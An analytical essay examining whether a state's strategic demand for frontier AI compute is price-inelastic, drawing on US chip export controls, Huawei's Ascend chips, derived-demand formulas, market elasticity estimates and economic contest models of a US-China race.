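# The argument that strategic demand for frontier compute is price-inelastic

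## The claim and what price elasticity measures

Some analysts of the rivalry between the United States and China hold that a state which sees artificial intelligence as decisive for its security will buy the computing power it wants at almost any price. In economic terms, they claim that strategic demand for frontier compute is price-inelastic. If they are right, higher chip prices make such a state spend more but only slightly reduce its AI capability. Frontier compute means the AI chips and data centres needed to train and run the most capable current models. Strategic demand is the part of demand for compute that comes from a state's security aims rather than commercial return.

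A concrete version of the claim dates from October 2025, when Washington was considering whether to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China a cut-down model called the B30A. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, opposed the sale. Its paper *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, Nvidia's flagship chip, and added that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

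An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers originally designed for video games, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia's recent generations are Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell (which includes the B300) and Rubin. Developers train frontier models on thousands of chips networked together. GPT-4 took about 25,000, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A buyer with weaker chips can therefore often reach the same total computing power by buying more of them.

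IFP's 20% is the estimated extra cost of building an equivalent cluster with B30As instead of B300s. The B30A would have half the B300's performance, so a Chinese laboratory would need twice as many. Twice as many servers, at an estimated 55% of the price each, would cost 1.1 times as much. Networking costs would double because they grow with the number of chips. Energy costs would fall to about 0.8 times the B300 level because a B300 server draws an estimated 2.4 times the power of a B30A server. IFP weighted these by their shares in the cost of a B300 cluster (71% servers, 19% networking, 10% energy) and got 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8, or about 1.24. Several of the inputs are extrapolations from older Nvidia chips. The remark about subsidies is a judgement, with no figure for what Beijing could or would pay.

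Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping listed goods to listed places. In the United States the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them, and it has tightened those on advanced chips in stages since October 2022. Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse any application to send an H200 to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It now judges such applications case by case, and the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for compulsory testing on their way to China. The rules also cap sales to China at up to 850,000 H200s, half of what American customers had bought, as calculated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The United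 States still bars the sale of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. In November 2026 BIS also issued a rule requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent remote access from circumventing the existing restrictions. The American rules thus combine a fee, which raises the price, with limits on quantity, and the inelasticity claim applies directly only to the fee.

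### Who asserts the claim and who disputes it

Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, states the claim most broadly. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, treats advanced chips as a way to lower the cost of AI, so losing access to them means paying more for it. He writes that China will "absorb any higher upfront costs, especially for AI-based military and strategic technologies", because it expects to recover them later through scale and manufacturing strength.

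Other reports make the point about particular costs. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that Chinese chipmakers waste more of their output than foreign competitors do, but have state-backed funding to compensate. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Beijing subsidises energy for data centres that use less efficient domestic chips. This is better evidence than a forecast because the state is already paying. But it is paying a premium for Chinese chips, which doesn't show that it would pay one for American chips.

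People who accept the claim can still disagree about policy. Kumar concludes that the United States should abandon chip controls because he thinks they deprive it of a large market and barely slow China. IFP also thinks Beijing would cover the extra cost, but it wants Washington to keep powerful chips out of China altogether.

Defenders of the controls often reply that the controls are meant to raise China's costs, and that they succeed. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese firms with inferior chips need more chips, more power and larger buildings to reach the same performance, and that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches at large markups. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the controls "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development".

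This reply treats two effects as one. A higher cost may reduce the compute that China obtains, which would contradict the inelasticity claim. Or China may obtain the same compute and have less money left for everything else, which the claim predicts. FDD's most striking evidence doesn't support either effect very directly. It cites Chinese technology founders who name export controls, rather than money or engineers, as the main constraint on their work. Founders who have money but cannot get chips face a limit on quantity, so their complaint is little evidence of how they would respond to a higher price.

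The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours selling to China, implicitly disputes the claim. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) welcomed the H200 decision but objected that the 25% fee would undermine the decision's purpose of bringing revenue to American chipmakers and keeping Chinese firms on American technology. That objection holds only if Chinese buyers respond to price. If they would buy the same number of H200s at any price, Nvidia could pass the whole fee on to them without losing sales or revenue.

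### Price elasticity and the spending test

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent:

elasticity = −(percentage change in quantity) ÷ (percentage change in price)

The minus sign makes elasticity positive. Demand is inelastic when elasticity is below 1, unit-elastic when it equals 1, and elastic when it is above 1.

Total spending is price times quantity. When the price of chips rises by 1%, the number bought falls by a percentage equal to the elasticity, so spending changes by roughly (1 − elasticity) percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, spending rises by about 0.7%; with an elasticity of 2, it falls by about 1%. Demand is therefore inelastic if total spending rises when the price does.

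Suppose a state buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, for $3 billion. US online prices for an H200 start at about $30,000, according to IFP. The table shows what happens after a 20% price rise, the size of IFP's cost penalty, and after a sixfold rise. The larger rise is plausible, since *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports markups of five to six times US prices. Each row assumes a constant elasticity.

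| Elasticity | Chips bought after a 20% rise | Spending | Chips bought after a sixfold rise | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $3.6 billion | 100,000 | $18.0 billion |
| 0.3 | 94,700 | $3.4 billion | 58,400 | $10.5 billion |
| 1 | 83,300 | $3.0 billion | 16,700 | $3.0 billion |
| 2 | 69,400 | $2.5 billion | 2,800 | $0.5 billion |

Inelastic demand protects a state's capability much better against small price rises than against large ones. In the 0.3 row, where demand is clearly inelastic, the state buys only about 5% fewer chips after a 20% price rise, but more than 40% fewer after a sixfold rise.

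Commercial demand for compute, by contrast, may be elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) models a market for inference, the running of trained AI models for users. It assumes, without measuring it, that the elasticity of demand is greater than one, so total spending grows as the price falls. Companies could have elastic demand for the same chips that a defence ministry would buy at almost any price.

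The spending test works only if nothing except the price has changed. A demand curve shows how much a buyer would purchase at each price, and a change in price moves the buyer along it. News that a rival has built a giant data centre shifts the whole curve, because the buyer now wants more at every price. CNAS (2026) describes such a shift across the industry, with surging demand for AI outweighing efficiency gains and the strain showing in chip rental prices. When prices and purchases rise together in a market like that, the rise is not evidence of inelastic demand. Expectations can also shift the curve. IFP notes that in 2024 Chinese firms used government subsidies to stockpile chipmaking equipment, and several foreign suppliers drew well over 40% of their revenue from China. Indifference to price might explain the stockpiling, but so would fear of further export controls.

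Elasticity also depends on how long the buyer has to adjust. Chinese developers have written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and ITIF says that moving to Huawei's rival platform can bring costly delays. For the first few months after a price rise, they may have little choice but to pay. Over several years they can rewrite the software, and ITIF expects that developers who have switched may not want to switch back. A price rise that barely reduces sales in the first year can therefore still lose the customer within five years.

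Income elasticity, by contrast, is the percentage rise in purchases when the buyer's income grows by one percent and prices stay the same. Evidence about income can easily be misused to support a claim about price. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND, who expects China's central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if economic growth stays weak. Even if he is right, those governments might still buy less if the price doubled.

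The debate over chip exports also involves inelastic supply, which describes manufacturers rather than buyers. In IFP's scenarios, manufacturers either make extra chips for China (elastic supply) or divert them from other customers (inelastic supply). In the baseline case for 2026, the United States gains 2.4 times as much computing power as China if supply is elastic and 1.7 times as much if it is inelastic. The scenarios fix China's purchases in advance, so they contain no estimate of how China responds to price.

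### Three strengths of the claim

People who call strategic demand inelastic may mean any of three things.

- The absolute version holds that quantity does not respond to price at all, so that elasticity is zero. Kumar's phrase about "any" higher costs, read literally, commits him to this. It cannot be true at every price, because no state has unlimited money.
- The moderate version holds that quantity responds less than proportionally, so that elasticity lies between 0 and 1. This is the textbook meaning of inelastic, and it is compatible with serious losses of capability when the price rises a lot.
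- The local version holds that quantity does not respond to the modest price rises now in question, such as the B30A's 20% cost penalty or the 25% fee on the H200. This is all that IFP's remark about subsidies requires.

The local version is the easiest to defend but supports the fewest conclusions. A government could barely change its purchases in response to a 25% fee and still cut them drastically at five times the price, so evidence that Beijing would pay the fee is no evidence for the absolute version.

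### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the full argument step by step. The version below is reconstructed from what they say and what their conclusions depend on.

1. The state believes that AI will be decisive for its security.
2. What counts is its compute relative to a rival's, and not the absolute amount.
3. Nothing substitutes well for frontier compute.
4. The state's budget for the purpose is large relative to the bill.

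Therefore, when the price of compute rises, the state pays more and buys almost as much as before.

A belief that AI is decisive raises what the state would pay for compute as a whole, but it does not by itself make demand inelastic. Elasticity depends on how quickly the value of one more chip falls as the state buys more. If the last tenth of a planned cluster is worth barely more than it costs, a small price rise is enough to make the state cancel that tenth, however highly it values the rest.

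There is also less evidence than one might expect that Beijing holds this belief. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a US Senate committee that compute is likely to be the decisive factor in the AI competition, and that China's government is willing and able to mobilise resources behind strategic technologies. *Securing the AGI Laurel* attributes to strategic planners the idea that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, will usher in a "hundred-year dynasty". Both describe the contest mainly as Washington sees it. FDD cites a Chinese source, Xi Jinping's order to keep core technologies firmly in China's own hands, but a leader who wants self-reliance has a reason to refuse American chips even when they are cheap.

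Rivalry could make the demand curve steep, because a state that fears falling behind may believe that every chip it forgoes puts it further behind. CSIS doubts that the ratio of national chip totals is the right measure. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but argued that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the leading American ones, not national parity. A state with that goal would pay a great deal to reach the required scale and much less for chips beyond it.

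Kumar's own view of substitutes weakens the premise that demand is inelastic. He expects clever software, better chip packaging and cheap, plentiful electricity to make up for much of what China loses. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute are not substitutes at the frontier, where developers need both. Rhodium Group likewise calls efficiency a complement to compute. If Kumar is right, higher prices for Nvidia chips would considerably reduce China's purchases of them but only slightly reduce its capability. His conclusion about export controls might still hold, but demand for the chips would be elastic.

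Whether China's budget is large relative to its chip bill depends on the period counted. According to an industry estimate cited by The Cipher Brief, the government has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030, an average of at least about $9 billion a year. CNAS thought China could buy 850,000 H200s, which would cost about $23 billion at the $27,000 each that sellers were reportedly asking, according to IFP. A 25% price rise would add nearly $6 billion, which is small relative to the whole programme but more than half of an average year's commitment.

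## Who buys compute, and what can replace it

Buyers want AI chips for what the chips can produce. A company uses them to train models and serve customers, and a defence ministry wants whatever the resulting AI can do. Economists call this derived demand: demand for an input that exists because of demand for its output. Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out what makes such demand elastic, and a simple version of their rule is:

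elasticity of demand for compute = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here s is compute's share of the cost of the output, and η is the price elasticity of demand for that output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a buyer replaces compute with other inputs when relative prices change.

Suppose the price of compute rises 1%. The output then costs s% more to produce, so customers buy sη% less of it and the producer needs sη% less compute. The producer also shifts towards other inputs, which cuts the compute used per unit of output by (1 − s)σ%. If compute is 60% of cost, σ is 0.3 and η is 0.5, the elasticity of demand for compute is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.42. The table changes one of these illustrative numbers at a time.

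| Case | s | σ | η | Elasticity of demand for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Better substitutes | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Output buyers nearly indifferent to price | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Output buyers sensitive to price | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Compute a small part of cost | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The result is a weighted average of σ and η, so it lies between them. If both are below 1, demand for compute is inelastic whatever the cost share. A larger share makes demand more elastic only when η exceeds σ. A state that thinks AI is decisive may have an η close to zero and below σ, in which case a larger share makes demand less elastic. For example, with σ at 0.3 and η at 0.1, raising the share from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the elasticity from 0.26 to 0.18.

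The formula applies to small price changes and assumes that producers can get more of the other inputs without driving up their price. This assumption fits Chinese chips poorly.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. In October 2025 its best chip was the 910C, and IFP estimated that Nvidia's B30A would deliver 2.9 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price. A buyer who considered only that ratio would stay with Nvidia until its chips cost nearly three times as much. A 25% fee would cause no switching and a fivefold markup would cause a great deal, so a single value of σ describes this choice poorly. Electricity costs raise the price at which buyers would switch even further, since IFP estimates that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much performance per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix system.

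Manufacturing explains part of the gap. According to a commentary from the Asia Society, the most advanced process at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, costs 40 to 50% more than the equivalent at Taiwan's TSMC. SMIC also gets only about a third as many working chips from each batch.

Huawei has improved its products since IFP's comparison. According to Tom's Hardware, its Ascend 950PR is supposed to deliver almost three times the computing performance of the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. That would bring it near the H100 in raw speed, although slow memory could limit its performance. Huawei planned to start renting out clusters of Ascend 950s in China on September 30, 2026, and abroad two months later, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in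 2027, but The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still places Huawei's products behind Nvidia's best.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters early, but also that Huawei admits it cannot make enough Ascend chips. The shortage matters more for the elasticity of demand than the chips' specifications do. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, higher Nvidia prices cannot increase the supply of Ascends. One Chinese company can still switch to Ascends by outbidding another, but China as a whole cannot, so the extra demand raises Ascend prices and lengthens queues.

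Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a country's total compute is only part of what matters. Even if more chips can make up for weaker ones, someone has to manufacture them. IFP collected forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (the number of B300s that would provide the same computing power). It expected American firms to produce 6.89 million.

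Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production of AI processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Silicon wafers are less scarce. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 a month for its processors, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has an estimated advanced capacity of 60,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period, so its lead in total computing power only shrinks from roughly 200-fold to roughly 100-fold. Chinese chips should therefore become a better substitute over several years, but a large shortfall will remain.

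The 2025 pause in official Nvidia exports to China was a partial test of substitution. According to Epoch AI, about one million Nvidia processors reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. By the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Yet China's share of the world's AI compute had fallen over time, to just over 5%. Chinese buyers replaced some of the missing chips and went without the rest. They were responding to a lack of supply, and Beijing was also steering them towards domestic products, so the episode doesn't directly measure σ.

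### Renting abroad and waiting

For Chinese companies, renting the same Nvidia chips abroad has been a better substitute than the Ascend. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was spending billions of dollars on leased data centres overseas to use Nvidia's best hardware legally, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. A company that can rent abroad has little reason to pay a large premium at home. The licensing rule that BIS issued in November 2026 covers large rentals of this kind, so it should make demand for chips inside China less elastic.

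Time is another possible substitute. A training run that needs 100,000 chips for three months could run on 50,000 chips for six months at the same efficiency. The longer run needs fewer chips at once but the same number of chip-hours. A developer who rents by the hour therefore saves no money, and one who owns the chips has to commit them for twice as long.

A company that is short of compute can make its customers wait. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, limited new registrations for its coding product to 20% of their earlier daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers, according to the Asia Society commentary. This let Zhipu get by with less compute, but it lost customers it could have served. For a state, the harm from delay depends on what a rival does in the meantime, and a state that believes it is in a close race would find waiting a poor substitute for compute.

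### Researchers and better algorithms

A laboratory short of chips can hire more researchers, who may design experiments more carefully or find algorithms that need less computation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how well this works. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems doing AI research could accelerate progress without additional chips, which depends on the same σ.

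They assembled 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company-year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of compute and research compute use. In their baseline model, compute per employee rose 2.58% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which makes researchers and compute easy substitutes.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the best current models, so its compute input is the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

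The two results conflict because the models measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. The laboratories shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could substitute for labour. The other uses the price of a single frontier-scale experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. The laboratories still devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labour.

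The second model is closer to the strategic question, since a state that wants the most capable systems has to test ideas at or near their scale, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute at a third of training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments is constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The baseline has a problem too, because adding training compute to the regression completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

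Demand for compute is elastic under one estimate of σ and inelastic under the other. With s at 0.6 and η at 0.5, as before, a σ of 2.58 gives an elasticity of 1.33, and a σ of zero gives 0.30. This comparison still overstates how easily buyers can replace compute, because Whitfill and Wu studied only research compute, and hiring more scientists can't replace the compute used to answer customers' queries.

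Later theoretical work leaves the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental, training and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental and training compute out of its model. Whitfill and Wu treat automated AI researchers as copies of a program that run on inference compute, so a country short of chips can also run fewer of them. Human researchers don't need inference compute to work, but their supply is limited.

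Algorithmic progress can look like substitution even when higher chip prices didn't cause it. A laboratory that discovers a more efficient training method will use it whether chips cost $20,000 or $100,000, so σ should include only the additional savings that result from a higher price. Greater efficiency also doesn't always reduce the number of chips a company wants. If compute were the only cost, a 1% efficiency gain would make the output about 1% cheaper and raise its sales by about η%, so compute use would change by roughly (η − 1)%. It would fall when η is below 1 and rise when η is above 1. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox.

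### Companies and the state

Most frontier compute belongs to companies that expect to make money from it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five companies rent much of it to others, including the leading AI developers. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to its president's testimony, cited by Epoch AI.

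Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together, so spending figures have to serve as a guide to individual buyers. In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan, Tencent's 52.8 billion and Baidu's 11.4 billion, according to an analysis by the rating agency Moody's reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Together they spent about 132 billion yuan ($20 billion), though not all of it on AI. ByteDance was planning to spend up to $70 billion over the year.

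China's national data centre plan amounts to less per quarter than those three companies spent. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, puts it at 2 trillion yuan over five years, or 100 billion a quarter. Officials expected the programme to generate that much investment in total, so it isn't all government money. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, thinks the recent growth in China's technology investment probably reflects data centres built by large online commerce companies.

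Bank of America's estimate suggests instead that the state could have supplied around 60% of China's AI capital spending in 2025. The bank expected a total of 600 to 700 billion yuan, with up to 400 billion coming from government, as Fintech News Hong Kong reported. But researchers at Renmin University expected the big technology companies and the three main telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI that year, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. Added to the government's 400 billion, that exceeds Bank of America's total, so the estimates must overlap or define AI investment differently. The telecoms operators are state-owned, so their spending could be counted as either government or corporate. By 2026 corporate spending had grown so much that a government majority looks unlikely, at least for frontier chips, but the state's share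 is uncertain.

When several groups buy the same chips, the elasticity of total demand is the average of their elasticities, weighted by the quantity each buys. Suppose the state buys 10% of China's compute with an elasticity of 0.2, and companies buy the rest with an elasticity of 1.0. The elasticity of total demand is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.92, so the market as a whole looks almost unit-elastic even though the state barely responds to price. If the state's share were 60%, the elasticity would fall to 0.52.

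The weights also change as the price rises. In the 10% case, a sixfold price rise would cut companies' purchases from 90 units to 15 and the state's from 10 to about 7. Total purchases would fall by 78%, and the state's share of them would rise from 10% to almost a third. Chinese purchases could therefore collapse while the security services still bought most of the compute they wanted, so inferring their elasticity from total purchases would be a mistake.

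Counting buyers may also understate strategic demand, because a government can pay a technology company for military work, cover part of its chip bill or order it to hand over computing capacity. If Beijing can take a tenth of the compute that companies already own, the price of new chips has little immediate effect on its access.

### How companies respond to price

The 1.0 for companies in that example is an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of language models. Developers pay per token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Several companies often serve the same open model at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues could see how daily use of the same model changed with price.

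A regression that did not control for differences between models gave a price elasticity of 0.55. This is too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and adding controls for each provider and for daily changes in each model's popularity raised it to 1.11.

These figures overstate how much total use responds to price. A developer who switches to a cheaper provider of the same model still uses AI, and some switching is automatic because OpenRouter's software chooses providers partly by price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. It could be larger over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

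Another analysis of OpenRouter data, *State of AI* (2026), also describes overall demand as inelastic. It finds that businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices, while hobbyists and developers running routine jobs move to cheaper models. It also finds that some very cheap models attracted enough new uses to raise total consumption, which suggests that demand from these hobbyists and developers can be quite elastic.

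Other published figures are assumptions that could easily be mistaken for findings. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) added AI to a long-run model of the American energy system. They assumed that demand for computation has a price elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, and also tested 1.2. They took the range from research on other digital services, including internet access and Bitcoin, and argued that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. Their conclusion that price has little effect on AI's electricity use therefore depends heavily on the elasticity they assumed. Pass's model of the inference market has the same limitation in the opposite direction, because it assumes an elasticity above 1.

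The argument from a small cost share also applies less well to China. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) cites an analysis in which the Chinese magazine Caijing calls restricted access to high-end chips the most critical cost burden for AI there. Chinese companies may struggle to pass that cost on to customers. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* describes intense price competition among Chinese models and few paying chatbot users. Alibaba's capital spending rose by 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell by 75%. A company in that position can keep buying for a while if it expects growth, but it has stronger reasons than a defence ministry to cut back when chips become more expensive.

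The OpenRouter estimates describe demand for AI services, so they belong in the formula as η. If η for the whole market is 0.5 and σ is 0.3, companies' elasticity of demand for compute is 0.42, as in the starting case. If the state still buys 10% of compute with an elasticity of 0.2, total elasticity is 0.40, well below the 0.92 in the earlier example. If σ is instead 2.58, as in Whitfill and Wu's baseline, total elasticity rises to 1.22. Poor substitutes can therefore make companies' demand inelastic without any security motive. A Chinese company that keeps buying after a price rise may have nothing else to use.

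## How a race for relative position changes demand

A defence ministry, unlike a company, may keep buying compute because a rival state is buying it too. Economists have modelled this kind of rivalry for decades. In their simplest models, a side whose chips become more expensive than its rival's usually cuts its purchases at least in proportion, so fear of falling behind does not make it willing to pay almost any price.

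### A contest with unequal chip prices

In a contest model, rivals spend to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the outcome depends on their relative effort. The economist Gordon Tullock popularised the version used here. Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists lobbying, lawsuits and wars among the applications.

Suppose country A buys x units of compute at a price of cA each, and country B buys y units at cB. Winning is worth V to either country, and each country's chance of winning equals its share of the total compute. Each maximises its expected gain minus its bill:

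A: V·x/(x + y) − cA·x

B: V·y/(x + y) − cB·y

Each country buys until one more unit adds only as much expected gain as it costs. For A this means V·y/(x + y)² = cA, and for B it means V·x/(x + y)² = cB. Dividing one equation by the other gives cA·x = cB·y, so the two countries spend the same amount of money and the one with cheaper chips gets more compute for it. Adding the equations gives x + y = V/(cA + cB). Together these results determine what B buys:

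y = V·cA/(cA + cB)²

A 1% rise in cB raises the sum cA + cB by cB/(cA + cB) percent, and B's purchases are inversely proportional to the square of that sum. The price elasticity of B's demand is therefore 2cB/(cA + cB).

| B's price relative to A's | B's compute (equal prices = 100) | A's compute (equal prices = 100) | B's chance of winning | Elasticity of B's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
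| 1.2 | 83 | 99 | 45% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 44 | 89 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 11 | 56 | 17% | 1.67 |

At equal prices, B's demand is unit-elastic. When B pays five times A's price, it buys only 11% as much compute as it would at equal prices. A also buys less, because it needs less compute to stay ahead.

B spends less because the higher price puts it behind, and extra compute changes the outcome most when the contest is close. When B has an even chance of winning, 1% more compute raises that chance by about 0.25 percentage points. When its chance is one in six, the same 1% raises it by only 0.14 points.

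The value of the prize affects how much compute B buys but not the price elasticity of B's demand. If both countries decide that AI matters twice as much, both buy twice as much compute at every price, and B still cuts its purchases by the same percentage when the price it pays rises.

This result depends on the two countries valuing victory equally. If B values it twice as much as A does, B's elasticity at equal prices drops to 0.67, which is inelastic. But if B also pays five times A's price, its elasticity is 1.43, which is still elastic. The inelasticity claim would hold only if Beijing valued winning considerably more than Washington does, and the required difference grows with the price gap.

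B would cut back further if A did not also reduce its purchases. In Corchón's simplest example, a contestant facing a growing rival does best to buy more while the rival is small and less once the rival is large. Suppose A keeps all the compute it held at equal prices, perhaps because American companies bought it for commercial reasons. B's purchases then fall to 41% of their original level when its price doubles, and B stops buying at four times A's price. Extra rivals also discourage B. Corchón's condition for staying in a contest implies that a Chinese laboratory racing two American ones would drop out once its chips cost twice as much as theirs.

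Diminishing returns weaken these effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a contest in which AI performance grows as a power of compute, a pattern taken from experiments on neural networks. One illustration uses an exponent of 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles performance. With that exponent, and leaving aside the paper's treatment of safety, B's elasticity at five times A's price falls from 1.67 to 1.19, while at equal prices it remains 1.

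Chips are also only part of the cost of compute, which does make demand for them less elastic. Servers account for 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster in IFP's estimate, so a 1% rise in server prices raises the cost of compute by 0.71%, and B's elasticity with respect to the server price is 0.71 at equal prices, not 1. Commercial revenue makes demand more elastic. If revenue covers half the cost of every unit of compute in both countries, and stays fixed when that cost rises by 10%, B's net cost rises by 20% and the elasticity at equal prices doubles from 1 to 2. A purely military buyer should therefore respond less to price than one that also rents out its chips.

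### When the bigger buyer wins outright

A country with a fifth of its rival's compute has one chance in six of winning the Tullock contest. Its chance might be lower in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Economists model the extreme case as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the prize and every bidder pays its bid. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studies such contests between unequal rivals, and *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out the full set of equilibria.

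In this game, a country that buys a predictable number of chips is at a disadvantage. If B knew that A would buy 100,000 chips, B would buy either slightly more or none at all. In equilibrium, each country therefore chooses its quantity at random. Governments don't set their budgets at random, but a rival that cannot see their plans faces much the same uncertainty.

B would never buy more than V/cB units, because beyond that point the bill exceeds the prize. A can pay less per unit, but it never needs more than V/cB to win. It picks a quantity anywhere between zero and that limit with equal likelihood, which gives an average of V/(2cB). B stays out of the race with probability 1 − cA/cB. When it does take part, it also picks a quantity between zero and V/cB. Its expected compute is its chance of taking part multiplied by its average purchase:

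(cA/cB) × V/(2cB) = V·cA/(2cB²)

B's expected compute is inversely proportional to the square of its price, so the elasticity of B's demand is 2. A higher price lowers the most compute that B could sensibly buy and also makes B more likely to stay out. At five times A's price, B stays out 80% of the time, and its expected compute falls to 4% of the level at equal prices.

A's average purchase, V/(2cB), doesn't depend on A's own price, so A's elasticity is zero as long as its chips remain cheaper than B's. A buys what it takes to beat B, and B's price determines how much that is. A winner-take-all race therefore produces perfectly inelastic demand only in the country with the cheaper chips, which in the rivalry over Nvidia's products is the United States.

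These results can hold even if the bigger buyer doesn't always win the prize. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) cites work by Alcalde and Dahm showing that expected spending can be the same when luck plays some part, provided that relative effort matters enough. In the power-function version of the contest, this requires an exponent of at least 2, four times the value in Jensen and colleagues' illustration.

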